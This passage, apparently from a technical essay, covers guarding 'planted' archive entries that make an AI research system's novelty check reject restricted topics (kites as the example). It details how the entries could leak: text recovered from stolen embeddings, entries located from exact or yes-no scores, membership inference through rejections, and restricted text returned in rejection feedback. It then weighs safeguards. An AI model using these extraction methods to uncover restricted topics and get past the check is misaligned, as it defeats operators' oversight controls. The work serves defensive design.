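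For planted entries, people with the lowest tier of access could learn that some aeronautics topics are restricted, those with the next could learn that kites are one of them, and those with the highest could read the full abstracts. An outside auditor with the highest access could then tell rejections of restricted topics from rejections of ordinary duplicates. Declassification would matter more than it does for a stored dataset, because even after an operator lifted the restriction on kites, the system would keep rejecting kite research as old until someone removed the planted entries.

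The arrangement is deliberately slow, which is fine for occasional requests from people. But a novelty check reads the pool automatically, perhaps thousands of times a day, so no committee could review each use. Instead, the operator would have to approve the software once.

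## What embeddings, scores and rejection messages reveal about planted text

Planted entries can leak through what a program stores and sends out, even if it is the only program the operator allows to read them. A thief could copy the program's files, a user could study its scores, and the research system could receive planted text along with a rejection. Nobody has measured these leaks for planted entries, so we can only infer their size from attacks on other systems.

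### Labels, ideas and data

The harm from a leak depends on what the entries contain. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several ways true information can create risk. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as a blueprint. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to a powerful idea, even one that is already public.

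| Planted entry | Main hazard | What a reader gains |
|---|---|---|
| "Kite tails" | Attention | A place to look |
| "A kite tail that lengthens in gusts keeps the kite steadier than a fixed one." | Idea | Something to try |
| An abstract with the tail's material, dimensions and test results | Data | Details for building one |

Even a bare label can help someone looking for a way to do harm because, as Bostrom points out, they have a vast number of options to search through. Suppose aeronautics has 10,000 topics and 20 of them are restricted. Someone who investigated them in random order would go through nearly 500 on average before reaching a restricted one, and a leaked list of labels would remove that work. Secrecy can add to the hazard, because a person who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

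Full abstracts could be less dangerous than they look. If nobody has done the research, the operator has to invent the results, and invented measurements don't help anyone build a kite. The invented results probably don't weaken the match much, since most LLM judges compare the problem and approach. The idea hazard remains, though, because the idea in the abstract may still be sound.

### Recovering text from stolen embeddings

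An operator who stores only the embeddings of planted entries may still expose their text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that an attacker can recover text from a stolen embedding. Their method, Vec2Text, first uses a model to turn the embedding into a rough guess at the text. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the stolen embedding. A second model uses the difference to correct the guess, and the cycle repeats. For one sentence about a German painter, the first guess had the right name but the wrong birthday and birthplace, and the fourth guess matched the original exactly.

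The attack relies heavily on this repeated comparison. After 50 rounds, a version that embedded each new guess recovered 52.0% of the test passages exactly, compared with 4.2% for a version that didn't. An operator could therefore make the attack much harder by using an embedding model that outsiders can't run, but many pipelines use commercial or open models that anyone can run.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main result. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested the method on newer commercial models. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

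| Test | Embedding model | Text length | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| Seputis and colleagues | GTR-base | 32 tokens | 94.0% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | about 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | about 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| Elaasar and Lopes, general instructions | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 60–80 characters | 24.5% |
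| Elaasar and Lopes, health-related instructions | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 60–80 characters | 47.4% |

The one-line entry about kite tails is 77 characters long, within the range of lengths in the newest test. That test used only five rounds of correction and kept a single guess at each step, so an attacker who used more rounds and kept more guesses might recover more. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that repetitive phrasing may have contributed to the high rate for health-related instructions. If so, an operator should avoid writing hundreds of entries to one template.

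A full abstract is much harder to recover word for word. It usually has more than 200 tokens, and Morris and colleagues tested nothing longer than 128. But an attacker doesn't need every word, and at 81 tokens the recovered texts still scored 84 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals. On two collections of scientific texts of about 125 tokens each, the score was about 57, although Seputis and colleagues reached only 44 on one of them.

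Keeping the choice of embedding model secret may not help for long. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method that recovers the key meaning of a text from its embedding, with fewer queries and without training a separate attack model for each embedding model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates embeddings from an unknown model into the space of a known one, without any text that both models have embedded. This works because different models arrange meanings in similar patterns.

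In the main test of five models, the translated embedding was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates at least 82% of the time for every pair of models. On medical records, which differed from the training texts, the rate ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair. The main experiments used a million embeddings from each model, so a thief who stole a few hundred planted entries would have much less to learn from. Most of this protection would disappear if the thief also took the embeddings of the ordinary papers in the same database.

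### What noise and compression cost

Adding a little random noise to stored embeddings makes the original text hard to reconstruct while search still works. Morris and colleagues measured reconstruction with BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 100, and search quality with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top.

| Noise added to each number | Search quality (NDCG) | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
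|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Adding noise to the embeddings at a level of 0.01 reduces search quality by 2% and removes most of the attack's power, while ten times as much noise destroys both. However, the attack models were not trained on noisy embeddings, so an attacker who trained models on them might do better.

Seputis and colleagues tried compression instead, storing each number in eight bits. On a collection of arguments, BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0 and search quality stayed at 0.281. On short questions from Quora, BLEU fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. Compression needs no tuning, but it seems to protect short texts less, which matters if the operator plants one-line entries.

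Adding noise to embeddings can disrupt a novelty check even when search results stay good, because search depends on the order of the results and a duplicate filter depends on a fixed threshold. For an embedding of length 1 with 768 numbers, noise of 0.01 per number multiplies similarities by about 0.96. A kite proposal with a similarity of 0.82 to a planted entry would drop to 0.79 and get past a filter set at 0.8. The operator would have to lower the threshold to compensate.

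Noise and compression don't hide an entry's topic. The embedding of an entry about kites is useful only if kite proposals score close to it, so a thief can embed "kite tails" and a thousand other labels and see which comes closest. Jha and colleagues inferred topics from translated embeddings in this way. These defences can therefore reduce the data hazard in a stolen file, but they leave most of the attention hazard.

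### Locating an entry from its scores

A user who never sees the files may still locate an entry if the system reports exact scores. Suppose each idea is a point on a sheet of paper, the archive holds one planted entry at (3, 4), and the novelty score is the distance to it. Ideas at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 8) all score 5. The user knows where these ideas lie but not where the entry (x, y) is, and can write

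x² + y² = 25

(x − 6)² + y² = 25

x² + (y − 8)² = 25.

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 36 − 12x = 0, so x = 3. Subtracting the first from the third leaves 64 − 16y = 0, so y = 4.

In d dimensions, the same method needs d + 1 suitably spread readings. An embedding from text-embedding-3-small has 1,536 numbers, so a user would need 1,537 proposals, fewer than the about 4,000 ideas in the pipeline by Si and colleagues. The user could then turn the embedding into text with a method like Vec2Text.

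Real scores are harder to exploit. The equations work only if every score measures the distance to the same entry, but a score averaged over fifteen neighbours combines distances to different entries, and an LLM judge's grade isn't a distance. But a single score can still show that an unpublished entry exists. If novelty is one minus the similarity to the closest entry, a proposal whose closest published paper has a similarity of 0.4 should score 0.6. A reported score of 0.15 means that the archive holds an unpublished entry with a similarity of 0.85.

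A yes-or-no verdict reveals less. If the check rejects every idea within 5 units of the entry, a user can take one accepted and one rejected idea, test the midpoint, and keep halving the gap. Ten tests locate the edge of the rejected circle to within a thousandth of the original gap, and three points on the edge fix its centre, so finding the entry takes about 30 tests instead of three. In 1,536 dimensions it would take more than 15,000, and the user would face the difficult task of writing texts whose embeddings fall at chosen points.

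With a limit of 100 proposals a day, those 15,000 tests would take five months. Such a limit suits human users better than a research system, which may need to check thousands of ideas in one run.

Noise in the reported scores also helps, but a user can average much of it out. If the score for (6, 0) came back as 5.5, the user would calculate x as 2.56 instead of 3. Averaging 100 independent readings would cut the typical error to a tenth. The operator could return the same noisy score whenever someone repeats a proposal, but the user could then change a few words each time.

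### A novelty check as a membership test

*Retrieval-augmented generation* systems, in which an LLM answers questions using documents found by a search step, have a similar problem when their database is private. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) distinguishes *membership inference*, which tests whether a document is in the database, from extraction, which recovers its contents. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the usual membership test, in which the attacker turns the suspected document into a query and checks how well the system's answer matches the document.

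Success rates vary a lot between methods. *DCMI* (2025) reports that an older method falls to about 50% accuracy in some settings, no better than guessing, while the paper's own method gives consistent results with different search components. As its title suggests, the attack in *Five Queries Are Enough* needs very few queries, so only an extremely strict query limit could stop it.

A novelty check should be an easier target, because it is meant to report whether something resembles the archive. The audit by Liu and colleagues ran each check with the source paper in the pool and again without it, so it can be used to measure membership inference. Suppose a user rewords a suspected entry, submits it, and takes a rejection to mean that the entry is in the archive. If half of such suspicions are correct, the audit implies these results.

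| Check | User guesses correctly | Rejections that name the source |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 53% | 379 of 380 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 61% | 85 of 85 |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 88% | 292 of 380 |
| CoI-Agent | 94% | 362 of 368 |
| CLAIMNOV | 96% | 366 of 367 |

The middle column equals (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is how much the entry's presence raises the rejection rate. Planting works only if Δ is large, so an operator can't make a check respond strongly to planted entries without also revealing whether they exist. This is true even if the check returns only yes or no.

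The user still has to suspect the right topic. If only one suspicion in ten were correct, a rejection by CLAIMNOV would mean a 69% chance that the entry exists. The audit's rewordings started from the source text, which a user without access to the pool wouldn't have. CLAIMNOV rejected only 18% of the ideas that matched an earlier paper without being copied from it, so such a user could infer very little from an acceptance.

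### Messages that contain the planted text

The most direct leak is the feedback that CoI-Agent's check gives the idea generator, and it doesn't require an attack. *Chain of Ideas* (2024), which introduced the system, describes this step as refining drafts that are too similar to existing work. Returning the match is sensible when it is a published paper, but returning a planted entry puts the restricted text into the model's context, the input it uses to generate its output.

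Suppose the system makes a vague proposal to steady kites with extra drag. The novelty check rejects the proposal and returns a planted abstract that gives the material and length of a kite tail. This gives the system new details about the restricted topic, which it could use in a later proposal that looks permitted.

Returning only the reason for a rejection is not much safer. CLAIMNOV explains each rejection in one or two sentences. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the explanation describes the earlier paper's central idea and the kind of optimisation it uses. *Human-LLM Compound System for Scientific Ideation through Facet Recombination and Novelty Evaluation* (2024) uses a novelty checker prompted to write a review of 60 to 100 words comparing the idea with the retrieved papers. Either message could reveal as much as a one-line planted entry, even if the entry itself stayed hidden.

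If each rejection returns one of 300 planted entries at random, 300 rejections will reveal about 190 different ones. The second version of the AI Scientist could leak entries without rejecting anything, because the model that writes its proposals also receives the search results. The first version is safer because its novelty check returns only true or false.

### Comparing the safeguards

A separate judge with private access to the planted entries closes the most direct leak. The judge reads the proposal and the closest entries, and a small program passes only the yes-or-no verdict to the model that writes the ideas, without the entries or the judge's reasons. This also protects against proposals with hidden instructions to repeat the entries, because a judge that followed them could still send out only one yes or no at a time.

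Checking ideas costs little. In the pilot by Liu and colleagues, with pools of about 180 papers, it cost 8.7 cents per accepted idea with CLAIMNOV and 4.7 cents with CoI-Agent. At the higher rate, 4,000 ideas would cost about $350. However, a separate judge doesn't hide the pattern of verdicts, and neither would the encryption used for hidden lists of DNA hazards. If developers also use the verdicts as a training reward, the model may gradually learn which topics are restricted.

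Generic rejection messages hide which topics are restricted only if every rejection uses them. If the system cites a paper when it rejects an ordinary duplicate but gives no reason when it rejects a proposal on a restricted topic, the missing citation reveals the restriction. Using the same message for both, such as "This idea did not pass review", avoids this without falsely claiming that somebody has done the work. But the model proposing ideas then loses useful feedback about real duplicates and may keep proposing them.

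Short entries contain less to steal, but they are probably harder for a judge to match. Patent law has the same conflict between blocking and teaching. Short entries are also the easiest to recover exactly from an embedding, so an operator who uses them could avoid storing embeddings by keeping the text encrypted and computing the embeddings in memory when the check starts. This should take little time for a few hundred entries.

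Logging can reveal someone probing the archive, though it doesn't prevent leaks. A user trying to locate an entry would probably submit many similar proposals on one topic. A research system refining an idea does the same, so a person would have to review the flagged cases.

An operator who can implement only one safeguard should choose the separate judge, because it keeps the planted text away from the model that could use it. Query limits and logging are worth adding if outside users can submit proposals.

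### Topics the model already knows

Some of this caution may be unnecessary. A capable model has learned from much of the published literature, so it may learn nothing new from an abstract about a well-known kite design. For such topics, the added hazard is probably small, and the operator can plant existing abstracts instead of writing new descriptions.

But it may not be zero, because a model doesn't always use what it learned in training. Liu and colleagues used 160 proposals based on conference submissions, each with a contribution that a reviewer had attributed to a particular earlier paper. Without a pool to search, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named that paper first for at most one proposal, although the papers were old enough to have been in its training data. This is weak evidence that the model hadn't learned the methods, since a model can learn a method without learning its source. But a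 planted abstract would show the model the method, which is Bostrom's attention hazard applied to a machine.

The argument fails for unpublished topics, where the model can't have read the answer and planting would be most useful. Greater capability may even make those entries more dangerous. Bostrom notes that a well-prepared developer can work out the details from a general idea. A strong model might use the sentence about tails that lengthen in gusts to design the tail, choose the material and plan the tests, even if a weak model would do nothing with it. For unpublished topics, the operator may do better to leave the idea out of the archive and give a safety reviewer a broad rule, such as no research on kites.
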